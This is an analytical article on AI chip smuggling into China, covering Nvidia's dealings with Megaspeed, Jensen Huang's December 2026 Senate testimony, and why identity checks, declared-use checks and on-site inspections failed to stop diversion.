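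Nvidia has given differing accounts of why it stopped doing business with Megaspeed. In November 2025 it said it had asked the US government whether it had to cut the company off and was told no. In the summer of 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity. Huang told senators it was because Megaspeed had hidden boxes from inspectors. All three accounts could be partly true, but hiding boxes from inspectors is a much more serious red flag than a bad reputation. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

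### A conflict of interest

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that split from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

Huang testified that the affair lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News. Nvidia's chief executive was therefore in an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive when Nvidia decided whether to keep selling to Megaspeed and began looking for the missing chips. He told senators that he had not volunteered the information to Nvidia's board.

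Nvidia also contacted the agency that was investigating its customer. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the investigation.

There is no public evidence that the relationship changed any decision about Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it stopped the sales during it. Still, if Huang had told the board, the board could have assigned the Megaspeed decisions to someone else. Because that didn't happen, outsiders have less reason to trust Nvidia's statement that it found the chips.

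The most recent evidence is a late-November Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed restricted Blackwell chips at a large Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang (Raw Story, *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site*, 2026). Bloomberg traced one server rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Earlier reporting named Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres, as Megaspeed's suppliers. The Shanghai rack therefore suggests that restricted chips reached China, but not that they came from Megaspeed's missing 50,000.

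Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. If they are right, her network alone moved more chips than Epoch AI found in all its listed cases combined.

### The hearing of December 3, 2026

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. He later testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where its chairman, Tim Scott, asked him whether anyone was smuggling chips. Huang answered, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

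In a partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Jensen Huang blamed leaks along a long and complicated supply chain. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the people who rent Nvidia's chips, Huang replied, "they're not my customers". In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) also quote him calling the difficulty of knowing end users "a real problem for the world".

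In his written statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense, which includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. They also concern only Nvidia's customers, not the companies that bought from them.

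Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying, particularly about having counted every Megaspeed chip. Huang denied lying. When Senator Katie Britt asked about companies affiliated with restricted customers, he said Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia had learned of some of these firms from recent news reports.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This is less reassuring because it is unclear whether investigators had looked for any. Huang told Warren that he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling and that, as far as he knew, no law-enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records.

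Senator Warren said the Commerce Department had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed, and that President Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17, though he has said he will attend.

### Where the checks failed

Identity checks failed mostly because the buyers had no bad record. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered many more chips than its business seemed to need. He gives the example of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Chinese financing documents indicate that a firm owned by an internet liquor retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that Moonshot rents them from the drone company. Moonshot disputes the documents. Both traders would probably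 have passed a search for restricted names, but they might have failed a check that asked why they needed AI servers.

Declared use was also a weak check, because the buyer supplied the evidence for it. In the Supermicro case, the buyer allegedly supported a false declaration with false leases, so collecting more paperwork would not have made the check stronger. The power calculation is a better test because it compares the order with something the buyer doesn't control. BIS's approval of a company with an empty registered office suggests that it can make the same mistake as a seller.

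Inspectors followed up in several cases, but they often counted boxes instead of working chips. A broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI nonetheless lists those chips among the ones that reached China. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software requires a response from the chips themselves, so it should be harder to fool with replicas, but it would not have flagged the chips that Megaspeed kept in Malaysia and rented to Chinese companies.

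High resale prices gave middlemen a reason to evade all of these checks. Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the lower figure, middlemen who resold $2.5 billion worth of servers would take in an extra $1.25 billion. Reselling restricted chips is not illegal in China, and demand is strong. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* counted 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips.

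Sellers also gain from smugglers' orders, even if they know nothing about the smuggling. A compliance officer who stops a large sale costs the company money immediately, while any penalty may come years later or never. At Supermicro, the people who allegedly overrode the compliance team included a co-founder who ran business development. Nvidia has now created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls. How much these changes help will depend on whether the new officers and the committee can stop a sale that the chief executive wants.

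### Could the sellers have stopped it?

Jensen Huang is right that no company can stop smuggling alone, because each sees only part of the supply chain. The government may also have information that sellers lack. US officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang testified that nobody in the government had briefed him about her.

Nvidia's critics have good evidence that sellers had enough warning to stop some sales, even if Nvidia could not have stopped all smuggling. Supermicro's own compliance team was worried enough to hold back shipments. Megaspeed had a tiny office, directors in China and billions of dollars' worth of chips, all of which Nvidia could have discovered before 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company noticed a red flag in June 2025, yet Megaspeed was still receiving new chips five months later.

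The case against Hao Global's suppliers is weaker because little is public about what they saw. An order from an American company for delivery in the United States might have looked ordinary. The suppliers may never have seen the transfers from China, which went to Hao Global.

Sharing information with the government would help most against schemes that involve several sellers, such as a front company placing orders with each of them. It would help less when an executive wants a suspicious sale to go through. To guard against that, a company needs compliance staff whom the sales side cannot overrule, and it can arrange this without government help.

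### The cases nobody sees

These cases are probably not typical, because all of them were detected. Epoch AI points out that catching a smuggler once often exposes earlier shipments, which makes large and repeated schemes easier to find. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China, many of them selling only dozens a month. Court records contain little about businesses of that size. Cases also take time to reach court, so smuggling that took place in 2026 may not appear there until 2028.

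A list of successful smugglers cannot show how often the checks fail, because it omits the dishonest buyers whom sellers turned away. Epoch AI deliberately left out attempts it knew had failed, since it wanted to count chips that reached China. People who considered smuggling and decided against it leave no record.

Many Chinese buyers have been willing to pay 50% to 100% above the normal price for smuggled chips. This premium is some indirect evidence that the controls deter smuggling by making it riskier or more expensive. If smuggling were easy and safe, competition between smugglers should push the price in China down towards the normal one. However, part of the premium may reflect a shortage of chips.
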